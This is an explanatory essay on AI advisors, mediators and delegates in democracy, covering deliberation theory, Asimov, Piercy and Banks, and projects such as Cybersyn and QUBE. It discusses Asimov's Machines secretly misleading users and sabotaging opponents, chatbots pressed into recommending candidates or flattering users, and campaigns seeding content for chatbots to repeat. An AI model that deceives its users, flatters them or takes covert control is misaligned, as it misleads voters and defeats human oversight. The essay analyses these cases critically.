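# AI-Augmented Democracy and Personal AI Advisors in Imagined Futures

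## What AI-augmented democracy means

AI-augmented democracy is any use of AI systems to inform, mediate, represent or count citizens' views in public decisions. The term covers a voter who asks a chatbot about her ballot and software that drafts a statement a divided town might agree on. It also covers programs that argue or vote on a person's behalf, which so far exist mostly as trials. Many hopeful visions of the future, including imagined worlds written for scenario contests since 2022, go further and give every citizen a trusted personal AI.

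### One ballot question, three roles

A California voter in the autumn of 2026 has Proposition 4 on her ballot. It would lift a ban on public funding of candidates' campaigns, so that the state and local governments could set up public financing programmes (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The California Secretary of State's *Quick Reference Guide* gives her a few lines from each side. Supporters write that special interests want to keep the ban to protect their power, while opponents write that the measure allows special-interest money into politics. Both sides argue against special interests, and she has perhaps ten minutes to decide. Without AI, she might ask a friend, follow her party or leave the question blank.

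A personal AI advisor informs one citizen, filters information for her and makes recommendations, but she decides. Our voter could ask it what Proposition 4 changes, or how to reconcile her wish for lower taxes with her dislike of big donors. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay that imagines designing a government from scratch, compares such an advisor to a doctor. The patient wants a non-invasive treatment, a fast recovery and few side effects. The doctor explains that these goals conflict, finds out which matters most to the patient and recommends a treatment on that basis. Voters already use ordinary chatbots this way. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, told ChatGPT about his politics and spent hours going through his ballot with it.

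Even a plain summary involves a choice of what to stress. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot. Claude summed it up as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the topic for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money. Both descriptions could be accurate, but if a voter saw only one, their decision might well depend on which one it was.

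An AI mediator drafts statements that people who take part themselves might share. Our voter and her neighbours would each write a paragraph about public money in campaigns. The mediator might then propose that candidates should depend less on large donors and that any public programme needs a spending cap. The neighbours would criticise the draft, and the mediator would revise it. Once the text is finished, each of them still has to vote. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) divides this kind of work more finely, into moderation, translation, summarisation, writing assistance and facilitation. Most of these tasks belong to the mediator's role, though writing assistance is close to what an advisor does.

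An AI delegate speaks, ranks or votes on behalf of an absent citizen. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website that uses such delegates. Each user's agent interviews her and keeps a written memory of her views. It then joins discussions on its own schedule, writes an opinion for her and ranks the available statements. She can correct any of this afterwards, and a weekly email shows her one of the agent's recent actions. California does not let software cast ballots, but if it did, a voter's agent could vote on Proposition 4 for her, and she could learn how it had voted from a similar email.

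A delegate differs from a digital twin, which is a model built from data about a person to predict what that person would say or choose. A delegate may use a digital twin, but it also acts on the person's behalf, and ideally that person can overrule it. Low and colleagues point out that people simulated by researchers usually have no way to see or correct what their simulated versions do.

All three roles now rest on the same technology. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which fits a general model to a task or a manner. A reward model is trained to predict how highly people would rate a piece of text. An AI mediator can use one to predict which draft each participant would prefer, even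 though the participants are present to vote themselves. The Habermas Machine, the main example in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), works this way.

### Deliberation and aggregation

Aggregation means combining people's existing views into one result by voting, ranking or averaging. Deliberation means exchanging reasons to reach a judgment, and people may change their views in the process. An opinion poll on Proposition 4 aggregates views, while a jury deliberates and then aggregates its members' views by voting.

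The rule for aggregating preferences can settle the outcome. Suppose that 100 voters rank three policies: keep the ban on public money, let each city decide, or run one statewide programme. Thirty-five rank them in that order. Thirty-three prefer city choice, then the statewide programme, then the ban. The remaining 32 prefer the statewide programme, then the ban, then city choice. If each voter names only a favourite, the ban wins with 35 votes. Yet 65 voters prefer the statewide programme to the ban, 68 prefer city choice to the statewide programme, and 67 prefer the ban to city choice. Every policy loses to another by about two to one, so no amount of extra data about these voters can determine which one "the people" want.

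Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, reach a similar conclusion from democratic theory. In their view, a collective will does not exist apart from the procedures that represent it, and those representations can be reasonable without being final. They would therefore use AI summaries of public opinion as a guide, and they warn against making them binding. They also distinguish people's immediate opinions from what they would think after considering the matter. An ordinary poll collects immediate opinions on options that somebody else has framed. A deliberative poll, introduced by the political scientist James Fishkin, estimates what the public would think after consideration by questioning a representative sample, giving its members information and time to argue in small groups, and then questioning them again.

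AI systems blur the line between aggregating opinions and deliberating. A mediator that collects opinions once and returns a summary has only aggregated them, however thoughtful the summary sounds. If participants read the summary, object and change their minds, some deliberation has taken place. An AI delegate is harder to classify because it exchanges reasons in the citizen's absence. Low and colleagues leave open whether their platform can change the views of the people it represents or only combine them. A user may reconsider after reading the winning statement, but nobody can yet tell whether the statement caused the change.

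### Direct, representative and deliberative democracy

In a direct democracy, citizens decide the questions themselves, as Californians do with ballot propositions. The classic example is the Assembly of ancient Athens. About 6,000 men could gather on a hillside to discuss laws and vote by show of hands, according to *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (Fishkin, 2019). The city had 30,000 to 60,000 male citizens, so most were missing from any given meeting. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote.

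In a representative democracy, citizens elect people to decide for them. James Madison, one of the main designers of the United States Constitution, hoped that a small group of representatives would weigh arguments better than the crowd. Fishkin thinks that party discipline has since left legislators little room to weigh arguments, and that candidates have good reason to distort them when doing so wins elections.

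Deliberative democracy emphasizes discussion before the vote. It holds that people should hear and answer competing arguments, and that the views they form should count equally. Its best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, a group of citizens chosen by lot to study a question, discuss it and make recommendations.

Selection by lot also comes from Athens. A Council of 500, drawn at random from men who volunteered, decided which proposals could reach the Assembly. After losing and regaining its democracy at the end of the fifth century BC, Athens also required a randomly selected panel to hear both sides for a day and approve a proposal before it became law. Officials drew the names in public with an allotment machine, the *kleroterion*. Random selection gives everyone on the list the same chance of serving, and it makes a panel hard to bribe because nobody can predict its members.

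The method also scales, because a population's size barely affects how precisely a random sample represents it, as long as the population is much larger than the sample. A random sample of *n* people estimates a share *p* of the population to within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), 95% of the time. For an evenly split question and a sample of 500, that is about 4.4 percentage points in both California and Athens. But the sample's deliberation doesn't change the minds of the Californians who weren't selected.

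### Fishkin's trilemma

That remaining problem is part of what Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. The three goals are inclusion (broad participation), real deliberation, and political equality, meaning that each person's voice or vote counts the same. Familiar institutions achieve two at the expense of the third. Tessler and colleagues give an example of each failure. A mass vote includes nearly everyone and counts them equally, but doesn't require anyone to deliberate. Online forums are open to all and can host serious argument, but organised groups and people with time to spare may dominate them. A deliberative poll treats its members equally and has them deliberate, but it leaves out almost the whole population.

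Much of the difficulty is a lack of time. One vote among millions hardly ever decides anything, so a busy person has little practical reason to spend a weekend on campaign finance law. People who do are rarely typical. Organisers also have to recruit the participants, brief them, run the small groups and write up what they said.

People expect AI to help because it can do several of these tasks quickly and with little labor. A human facilitator cannot read a thousand opinions and draft a fair statement from them in an afternoon. Tessler and colleagues sketch how software might do it. An AI mediator would look for common ground among 1,000 residents divided into 100 virtual tables of ten. It would then repeat the exercise within ten clusters of tables, and once more among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level and trace what happened to their own table's view. This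 is a proposal, and the experiments behind it used groups of no more than five. The researchers warn that a statement thousands of people can endorse may be short and bland, and that checking it against a thousand opinions is itself hard.

Participants who use a mediator still have to read and write. Advisors make it easier to become informed, so they could make a mass vote more thoughtful without reducing the number of people who take part. Delegates remove the need to turn up, which is why Low and colleagues see them as a way past the limits of human attention. But delegates increase participation partly by replacing the citizen's own deliberation, so the trilemma still applies.

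Equality can also suffer if some citizens have better advisors than others. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which tested seven AI products on real voters' questions before the American midterm elections. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. On how and when to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, and ChatGPT about one time in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the researchers had partly used a developers' connection. The researchers replied that they got similar results when they compared it with the public website. Even if the gap is smaller than they measured, two people who ask the same question can get different help depending on which product they use.

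### Four assumptions

Designs for AI-augmented democracy tend to share four premises, and each is open to test.

The loyalty assumption is the premise that a personal AI serves its user rather than its maker, its owner or the state. Advice that follows the user's aims even when the provider would profit from something else would support the assumption, while advice that shifts with the provider's business interests or a government's wishes would count against it. Outsiders can hardly settle the question by inspecting the models because, as the researcher Rafael Batista told NPR, AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models choose sources. An agreeable AI is also not necessarily a loyal one. Johnson, the West Virginia voter, found ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser" that spoke well of whatever he leaned towards.

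The protection assumption is that a citizen's own AI can detect and neutralise manipulation by other people's AIs. It can be tested by comparing how well people resist a persuasive AI with and without an advisor. Better resistance with an advisor would support the assumption, while no difference, or an advisor that passes the manipulation on, would weaken it. Some campaigns are already trying to use advisors as a channel by writing material for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice NPR refers to as generative engine optimisation.

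The agreement assumption is that better information and procedure will resolve most political disagreement. It would be supported if groups' views converged after good deliberation and stayed together when a real decision depended on them. Continued division in well-informed groups, especially over values, would be evidence against it. A jointly approved statement is weak evidence either way, because it may record only that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Tessler and colleagues count such a statement as a legitimate form of common ground.

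The control assumption is that people who rely on AI advice still make the decisions themselves. It holds if users question the advice, sometimes reject it, and correct AI delegates that misrepresent them. It fails if they choose whatever the AI recommends. On *Habermolt*, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform's own software had ever revised an opinion submitted for them. This could mean that the agents were accurate, but it could equally mean that hardly anyone checked. The same doubt applies to AI advisors. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, all of them declined at first. After the reporters pressed them, in most cases by saying that the voter was in a hurry, four of the five listed candidates to fit the voter's stated politics. If a voter copies such a list into the booth, it is hard to say how many of her votes she decided herself.

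## Machine government in fiction, 1950 to 1994

Decades before voters had chatbots, science fiction writers were asking who is really in charge when a machine gives the advice. In 1950 the American writer Isaac Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict", a short story set in 2052. Four giant computers, called the Machines, each plan the economy of one world region. They tell factories how much to make and engineers how to build, but they cannot force anyone to comply. People trust them because, like Asimov's robots, they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

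### Asimov's Machines

Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, has noticed some small mistakes. A steel company has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a hydroponics plant in China has laid off workers. The Machines are not supposed to make even small mistakes, and nobody can check them. Mathematicians designed one artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps no human could follow the result. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the steel figures, it answers only that "the matter admits of no explanation".

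Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful businessmen and engineers who resent taking orders from computers. Managers responsible for several of the mistakes are members, so he concludes that they are ignoring good advice to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and keep its members out of every responsible job, though he knows this would restrict some civil liberties.

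Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him he has it backwards, because a Machine treats each act of disobedience as data and adjusts for it. If the best output for a factory is 100 tons and its manager always makes a fifth less than the Machine recommends, the Machine recommends 125 tons so that he makes 100.

Calvin thinks the Machines are making the mistakes on purpose, to remove their opponents from positions of power. An iodine producer named Vrasayana lost his plant after his Machine allowed a more efficient rival into the same city and never warned him to modernise. Villafranca, the engineer on the Mexican canal, swore that the Machine had given him a different answer before the accident than it gave afterwards. His superiors did not believe him and offered him a lower post, and he quit. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth. A Deseret News (2026) rereading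 of Asimov's robot stories finds this targeting more alarming than the economic waste.

The human managers set the agenda by choosing what to ask. But Calvin thinks that for the Machines the First Law protects humanity as a whole, so a Machine may mislead its user for everyone else's good. Personal AI advisors, by contrast, are assumed to be loyal to the user. Calvin also believes that Byerley, the one official who might have restrained the Machines, is a robot who has passed as a man throughout his political career.

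Byerley calls the situation horrible. Calvin replies that it may be wonderful, and Asimov gives her the last word. She argues that people never controlled their future, because they were always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces they did not understand. But the Machines, unlike a drought, choose their victims by their politics and hide what they are doing. Calvin also admits that she is guessing, and her guess is comforting only because Asimov has made the Machines practically incapable of error.

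### From advice to rule

In the story, a machine first gives advice, and people come to rely on it. They keep a formal right to refuse the advice, but hardly anyone does, and in the end the machine rules. This sequence is also useful for reading the later works.

Asimov uses different characters to show these stages. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, calls his Machine "just a convenience" that his people could manage without, but says in the same speech that they do what the Machine tells them. Ching Hso-lin, who is responsible for 1.7 billion people in the East, admits that his job is largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. Byerley describes the right of refusal when he observes that the Machines cannot enforce their instructions. Calvin describes the last stage, in which the Machines have absolute control of the economy and use it against the few people who refuse.

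Society can move from one stage to the next without passing a law, because following the advice is the sensible choice each time. In the early years of the Eastern Machine, waste was about a thousandth of one percent of production. A manager who overrode the Machine would almost certainly have done worse. After ten years of deferring to it, he would also have had little practice at deciding alone.

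Hiram Mackenzie, the official who runs the Northern Region in the story, rejects this picture and insists that the Machines are only tools. He gives the example of expert cotton buyers, who grade a bale by looking at a tuft, feeling it and listening to it crackle. They cannot explain how they do it, so nobody can turn their skill into data. Mackenzie concludes that people will always have to discover new facts and think of the right questions. He may be right, but people who supply facts do not necessarily get to make the decisions.

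### A single voter in "Franchise"

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", collected in *Robot Dreams* and set in November 2008, a computer called Multivac settles every American election, from the presidency down to local council seats. It already has most of the information it needs. According to Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), it lacks a way to measure certain "ineffable social influences". It therefore chooses and questions one representative American, Norman Muller, who supplies facts without deciding anything.

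Muller is a clerk in a small department store in Bloomington, Indiana. His interview lasts nearly three hours, and the only question he remembers afterwards is what he thinks of the price of eggs. Sensors record his heartbeat, blood pressure, skin conductivity and brain waves to show how strongly he feels about each answer. A technician assures him that Multivac will understand his feelings better than he does.

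Multivac selects Muller deliberately, unlike the Athenian lottery, which left selection to chance. It has billions of facts about the country and uses his reactions to estimate how everyone else's mind is working, rather than counting his opinion as a vote. In effect, it has built a digital twin of the whole electorate and needs Muller only to calibrate it. An opinion poll of one randomly chosen person would be hopeless, because the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 98 percentage points on an evenly split question.

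Multivac also chooses the questions, which even its technicians cannot predict. No official in the story suggests that anyone could overrule the result. Muller would rather not take part, but his wife talks him out of refusing, and a technician later tells him he has no choice. Government agents keep him at home for days and take away the newspapers and the television. Afterwards he must swear to keep the questions and his answers secret, and the technician refuses to tell him who won.

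The system also makes it hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Muller's wife tells him that Multivac is, but he remembers that people still curse a truck farmer named Humphrey MacComber for an unpopular administration, although MacComber only answered questions. Her father objects to the system for a different reason: "Maybe I want to vote cockeyed just for the pleasure of it." He could lose that freedom even if Multivac forecast his vote perfectly.

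Asimov does not seem to be recommending any of this. At the end Muller feels proud, and the narrator declares that the citizens of the "Electronic Democracy" have once again exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise". None of them has voted, so the line is almost certainly a joke.

### Councils in Mattapoisett

Marge Piercy's 1976 novel *Woman on the Edge of Time* imagines advanced technology without machine government. Its heroine, Connie, a patient in a New York mental hospital in the 1970s, makes contact with Mattapoisett, a future community in Massachusetts. *Woman on the Edge of Time by Marge Piercy* (Crane, 2022) gives the year there as 2137. Piercy leaves open whether Connie is visiting the future or hallucinating.

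Everyone in Mattapoisett has a kenner, a small computer worn on the wrist. It is an early version of the personal advisor, at least as a source of information, but it does not govern anyone. The residents set their own agenda and settle public questions by arguing in council meetings, with no machine's decision to overrule. People who disagree go on disagreeing after a decision is made. *Piercy — Woman on the Edge of Time*, an anonymous set of notes on the novel, contrasts Piercy's village, where decisions take time and conflicts between communities persist, with the smoothly running communities of Ernest Callenbach's *Ecotopia*.

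Mattapoisett stays at the first stage of Asimov's sequence. Its residents use computers for information but make decisions themselves. After looking up a fact, a resident still has to defend her view to her neighbours, who can tell her she is wrong. Residents therefore get regular practice in making decisions, which Asimov's officials no longer get.

Full participation takes time, and Science for the People's *A Review of Woman on the Edge of Time* raises the question of whether it is worth "interminable meetings". Piercy answers this partly by giving her characters more time. They have abolished the jobs that consisted of giving orders, handling money or making people do what they did not want to do, and they share the remaining work, most of it part-time. A voter with a full-time job and ten minutes for her ballot could not take part this much without a very different economy.

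Piercy also values company. In an essay on feminist utopias, she compares the societies that women imagine to "long coffee klatches" in which everybody is in everybody else's hair, and contrasts them with apartment houses where each person has perfect privacy in a "little electronic box". A citizen who works through her ballot alone with an AI advisor is closer to the apartment dweller, however good the advice is.

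Marge Piercy presents Mattapoisett as a good society, though not a safe one. Her website calls it enchanting but imperilled by the armies of a much bleaker future. The novel's alternative to machine rule, government by councils, works on the scale of a village where people can meet. Asimov's Machines coordinate supplies for more than three billion people, and it is much less clear that councils could do that without giving much of the work to computers.

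### Votes and Minds in the Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks tried to combine personal freedom, direct voting and machine government in the Culture, the setting for a series of his novels. The Culture is a civilisation of some thirty trillion people living among artificial intelligences, the most powerful of which he calls Minds. In a 2010 email interview, Banks told Roberts that he had begun to imagine it by the 1970s. He described its politics most directly in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay that K. MacLeod posted online for him in August 1994.

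Anyone in the Culture can propose a vote on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. On a local question, anyone who can reasonably claim that the result will affect them may vote. Citizens therefore control the formal agenda. But on Orbitals, the vast ring-shaped habitats where most of them live, the AI at the centre, or Hub, usually carries out their decisions and monitors the results. Humans take turns as liaison officers with little power of their own.

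The Hub also handles the Orbital's communications and serves as its library, so it can supply the facts before a vote, transmit the debate and then carry out the result. Citizens might find it hard to check its work without its help.

Passengers on a starship have less say. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. The Minds that control these ships need no crew, and Banks places the humans on board somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". They can make requests, but the essay describes no obvious way for them to overrule a ship that ignores them.

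The Culture has no laws, and it treats most bad behaviour as bad manners. Offenders may stop getting invitations to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and given a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to stop him killing again. People who crave power usually end up playing elaborate games that give them as much of it as they like. Those who want real power may leave for another civilisation, but they lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact, its diplomatic service, makes sure they do not arrive with too great an advantage. AIs that fit in badly can accept a redesign, a smaller role or a similarly restricted exile.

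### Is the Culture a benevolent dictatorship?

Critics have reason to doubt that the votes amount to self-government. Jacobs (2009) writes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* that the Minds "govern the worlds" where Culture citizens live. He treats the Culture as a liberal utopia, but one with dark places and perhaps the beginnings of its own critique. If the Minds govern, and humans could not run the habitats and ships without them, the Culture looks like a benevolent dictatorship. On this reading, it has reached the third stage of Asimov's sequence, or even the fourth. Citizens can vote against the machines' advice, but they may have no practical alternative to following it.

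One answer to this charge is that people can leave. Banks argues that states have a weak hold on people who live in space, because a ship or habitat must be able to supply almost all its own needs. A government could destroy a rebel habitat but would lose what it produced. A whole community with its own Hub can therefore leave much more easily than a single person, who must give up the Culture's technology. Leaving also requires somewhere different to go. Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, recalls a friend who compared the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand, which any breed comes to resemble within a couple of generations. If civilisations converge in the same way, people who dislike the Culture may eventually run out of alternatives.

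Defenders can also point to the Culture's abundance. Dictators often control people by threatening their jobs, homes or food. Asimov's Machines used milder economic pressure, under which opponents lost their positions but suffered no serious harm. The Culture has no material scarcity, and Banks says that nothing in it is compulsory, so a citizen who annoys a Hub need not fear poverty. But the Hub runs or helps to run the Orbital's manufacturing, transport and maintenance, so citizens are safe from economic pressure only as long as the Hub chooses not to apply it.

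Asimov relied on a law that robots cannot break to keep them loyal, while Banks relies more on character. Other AIs design the Culture's AIs to want to live, to seek understanding and to enjoy their own thoughts, and Banks argues that such minds might well agree to help the civilisation that made them. He admits that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with people, so the assumption of loyalty holds in the Culture largely because he filled it with machines that like human company.

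The split over the Idiran War, a major conflict in the Culture's history, is the best evidence that the Culture's votes are real. Ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight, a far more serious question than parkland or a supernova. The minority did not have to join in. It declared itself neutral, and many of its members stayed outside the main Culture after the war ended. Because machines voted too, the vote does not show that humans could outvote the Minds on something the Minds cared about, and Banks gives no such case in the essay.

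Banks clearly regards the Culture as a good society, but he sets a demanding standard for it. He thinks a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market, provided that most citizens take a "continual, intimate and decisive" part in choosing its goals and in designing and carrying out its plans. He writes that every real planned economy had lacked this, but that the Culture has gone beyond such planning. This makes it hard to tell how much of the designing its people still do.

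## Project Cybersyn and the electronic town hall, 1940 to 1992

Citizens of Banks's Culture can call a vote on anything at any time. In 1940 the American inventor Buckminster Fuller, best known for the geodesic dome, proposed something similar for the United States. He wanted a machine for "nation-wide voting daily and secretly by each adult citizen" and had the telephone in mind. The proposal appears in verse in his 1963 book *No More Secondhand God*, which Hoffman quotes in *Devise a mechanical means for nation-wide voting*. Fuller thought the engineering was simple, and pointed out that Americans already held three times as many telephone conversations in a day as there had been votes in the busiest presidential election.

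Fuller's main argument for daily electric voting was speed. Dictators were overrunning Europe in 1940, and he thought their greatest strength was that they could decide quickly. Daily voting would let a democracy decide as quickly without depending on one man's character. He rashly put the chance of effective cheating at nil, but he did want a trial. If direct democracy failed, he wrote, people could turn "with contentment" to something better.

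The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Digitizing Democracy for the 21st Century* credits Fuller with the idea of using technology for deliberative democracy. That seems generous, because the lines Hoffman quotes describe only the voting and leave discussion to broadcasters and newspapers. Fuller's plan would also require citizens to form an opinion every day. Liquid democracy later tried to lighten that burden by letting people pass their votes to someone they trust. Other inventors worked on the hardware. According to Gizmodo, the engineer Alfred Goldsmith devised a push-button set in 1945 that would send votes from the home by radio.

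### The design of Cybersyn

Banks complained that no real planned economy had given its citizens a decisive part in the planning, though Chile tried to build one that would. Salvador Allende became Chile's first democratically elected socialist president in November 1970, and by the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. The state soon had more factories than it could manage. Fewer than a quarter of the firms it took over in the first year had been on its takeover list, partly because workers sometimes seized their factories without waiting for permission.

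Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) reports that Beer based his plan for Chile on a five-level model of the human nervous system. The three lower levels would run daily production. The two upper levels would plan ahead and set the general direction, intervening in production only when the lower levels could not solve a problem. President Allende insisted that the system be decentralised and include workers in management. When Beer, explaining the model to him, reached the fifth level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

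Engineers began by visiting each factory, drawing a flowchart of its operations and choosing about five figures that showed how it was doing, such as the energy or raw materials it used. They also tracked the share of workers absent each day as a measure of "social unease". Once a day, each firm would send its figures to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that typed out messages sent over long distances. Chile's computing agency could spare time on only one mainframe, but the telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage.

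In Santiago, a set of programs called Cyberstride compared each figure with its normal range and discarded the ordinary ones. It then used Bayesian forecasting to estimate whether an unusual figure was a passing blip or the start of a lasting change. This method starts with a probability for each explanation and revises it as new data arrive. Suppose nine in ten sudden drops in a mill's output are blips, so the odds after one bad day are 9 to 1 in favour of a blip. Suppose also that a second bad day follows a blip one time in twenty, but follows a breakdown almost every time. After two bad days, the odds of a blip are 9 × 0.05 to 1, or 0.45 to 1, and the probability of a breakdown has risen from 10% to about 69%.

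Beer called the resulting alert an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. At first it would go only to the mill's government-appointed manager, known as an interventor, who would have a fixed time to correct the problem. If he failed, the alert would pass to the committee for the textile industry, then to CORFO's general managers, and eventually to senior officials meeting in an operations room. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom", since a longer limit gave a factory more independence.

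The operations room had seven chairs in a ring, surrounded by screens. Officials would press large buttons to call up charts, and they could thump the buttons to emphasise a point. They would also have an economic simulator, CHECO, for testing policies before adopting them.

### What ran and what stayed on paper

| Part of Cybersyn | Intended use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Carry daily figures from every nationalised firm | The government used it regularly until the coup |
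| Cyberstride | Detect trouble and alert the factory first | It produced its first printout in March 1972, but alerts did not follow the planned route |
| CHECO | Simulate the effects of policies | It never got past the experimental stage |
| Operations room | Help senior officials decide together | The team finished a prototype in December 1972, but it never became operational |
| Factory versions of the room | Give workers the same view on blackboards | They remained a plan |

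The most important gap between plan and practice was in the alerts. Factory managers were supposed to have a limited time to fix a problem before headquarters learned of it, which would protect the factory's independence. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. In his account the time limit played no part, so headquarters could learn about a mill's problem before its manager had a chance to fix it.

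The system was also slower than its publicity suggested. Espejo (2022), who directed the project in Chile, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* that data and reports arrived a few days late, which the team called "almost real time". This was still much faster than the six months that national statistics had taken before. By May 1973 the team had connected about 27% of the nationalised industries to some degree, and these brought in half of the sector's revenue.

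Cybersyn proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike that threatened to bring down the government. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where fuel was short and which trucks they could still use. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. One official credited it with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. Gómez-Venegas (2023), in *Frictions*, a collection on the history of cybernetics, therefore treats the network and data processing as the core of Cybersyn, rather than the much-photographed operations room.

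In Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her later book, Flores takes a more sober view. After the strike he still considered the system useful but no longer expected it to change Chilean society. It could do nothing about inflation, hoarding or the lack of foreign credit. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died that day. Officers tried and failed to understand Cybersyn, then dismantled the operations room.

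### Cyberfolk and the happiness dial

Cybersyn measured factories, and in March 1972 Beer proposed Project Cyberfolk to measure how citizens felt about their government. Participating households would each have a meter with a pointer that could move from extreme unhappiness to complete bliss. Viewers would adjust the pointer during a political speech on television, and the combined reading would go immediately to the studio or the government. Medina describes a plan for a representative sample of homes, while Morozov's *The Planning Machine* (2014) describes one for the whole nation, with a wall of the operations room reserved for the result.

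Beer's general theory suggests why the meter used a dial instead of questions. He measured a system's complexity by its variety, the number of different states it can be in, and he accepted the cybernetic law that a controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls. A questionnaire reduces the public's variety because people can choose only among the answers it lists. With a dial, citizens can react to anything in the speech, including something the government had not thought to ask about.

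But the government would then have to guess what people were reacting to. A low reading during a speech on food prices might mean that viewers disliked the policy, disbelieved the minister or had spent the afternoon queuing for bread. An average could also mislead. Suppose the dial runs from 0 to 10, and 60 homes out of 100 mildly dislike a proposal and choose 4, while the other 40 love it and choose 10. The average is 6.4, so an official would think the proposal was popular even though most homes disliked it. People would also have a reason to exaggerate once the government acted on the readings. If the 60 homes turned their dials to 0, the average would fall to 4.

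Beer hoped that fast readings would lead the government to respond to discontent instead of repressing it, but the same readings could also help a government repress it. He never explained in much detail how the signals would travel from people's homes. Unless the network stripped out each household's identity, it would record who had disliked which speech and when. Chilean critics were already making similar charges against Cybersyn itself. In early 1973, one magazine alluded to Orwell's Big Brother, and another announced that Allende's coalition "controls us by computer".

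Cyberfolk did not get far enough to test any of this. *Santiago Dreaming*, a newspaper account of the project, describes the meters of Beer's son Simon in the English town of West Byfleet, but the Chilean government never installed them in homes. Some of Beer's colleagues considered his larger political plans unrealistic.

### ORAKEL on West German television

Helmut Krauch, a systems researcher who advised the West German federal government, devised ORAKEL, a live television programme that combined debate with audience feedback. Public broadcasters showed it in 1971 and 1972, and Eva Schauerte describes it in a chapter of the collection that Gómez-Venegas edited. Experts debated in the studio, and a panel of citizens, selected as a cross-section of society, could interrupt them. Viewers telephoned their answers to questions about the debate. Students copied the answers onto punched cards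 for a computer, and two analysts explained the results on air.

The first programme, on environmental protection, drew almost 3,000 calls. About 80% of participants thought ORAKEL could establish what viewers believed, and two thirds wanted politicians to take its results into account. Because participants had chosen to call in, their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the country thought. A revised version drew more than 6,000 calls on nine questions, but apart from the environment, the topics did not engage viewers deeply. The discussion also had to stop while the calls came in, because the budget did not cover faster equipment.

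Politicians from both main parties asked what ORAKEL could add to a parliamentary democracy. Krauch was troubled that poorer viewers took so little part. It is not clear why the broadcasts ended after their second season. His research group was losing political support at the time, after an ambitious study of the Chancellery virtually failed. In the following years the group was closed and other institutes absorbed its departments.

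Krauch had borrowed from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. In their first experiment they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. The experts never met, but after each round the researchers showed them a summary of the group's answers and arguments and questioned them again. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at the start and from 167 to 360 after five rounds, though nobody could check whether they had become more accurate.

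### American town halls by cable and telephone

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at Columbia University, wanted citizens to talk to each other as well as to a studio. In the early 1970s he proposed MINERVA, a project that would link small groups by telephone conference and larger ones by cable television or radio. The small groups would pass their views to the larger ones, much as in the tree of virtual tables that Tessler and colleagues sketched half a century later. Etzioni's team tested conference calls with the League of Women Voters in New Jersey, whose members already cared about public affairs. MINERVA remained a research project, and no city built the full network.

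Warner Cable came closer to Fuller's machine with QUBE, a two-way television service it opened in Columbus, Ohio, in December 1977. Subscribers answered questions by pressing one of five buttons on a handset, and the totals appeared on screen almost at once. Around 30,000 households had QUBE by the end of the decade. They used it mainly for entertainment, though officials in the suburb of Upper Arlington held a planning hearing over it. The political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain objected in 1982 that people who press buttons in reply to somebody else's questions are not really taking part in politics. QUBE also raised the privacy problem that Cyberfolk would have faced, because Warner's computers could record what each household watched and answered. Two-way cable was expensive to run, and Warner cut the service back in 1984 after heavy losses.

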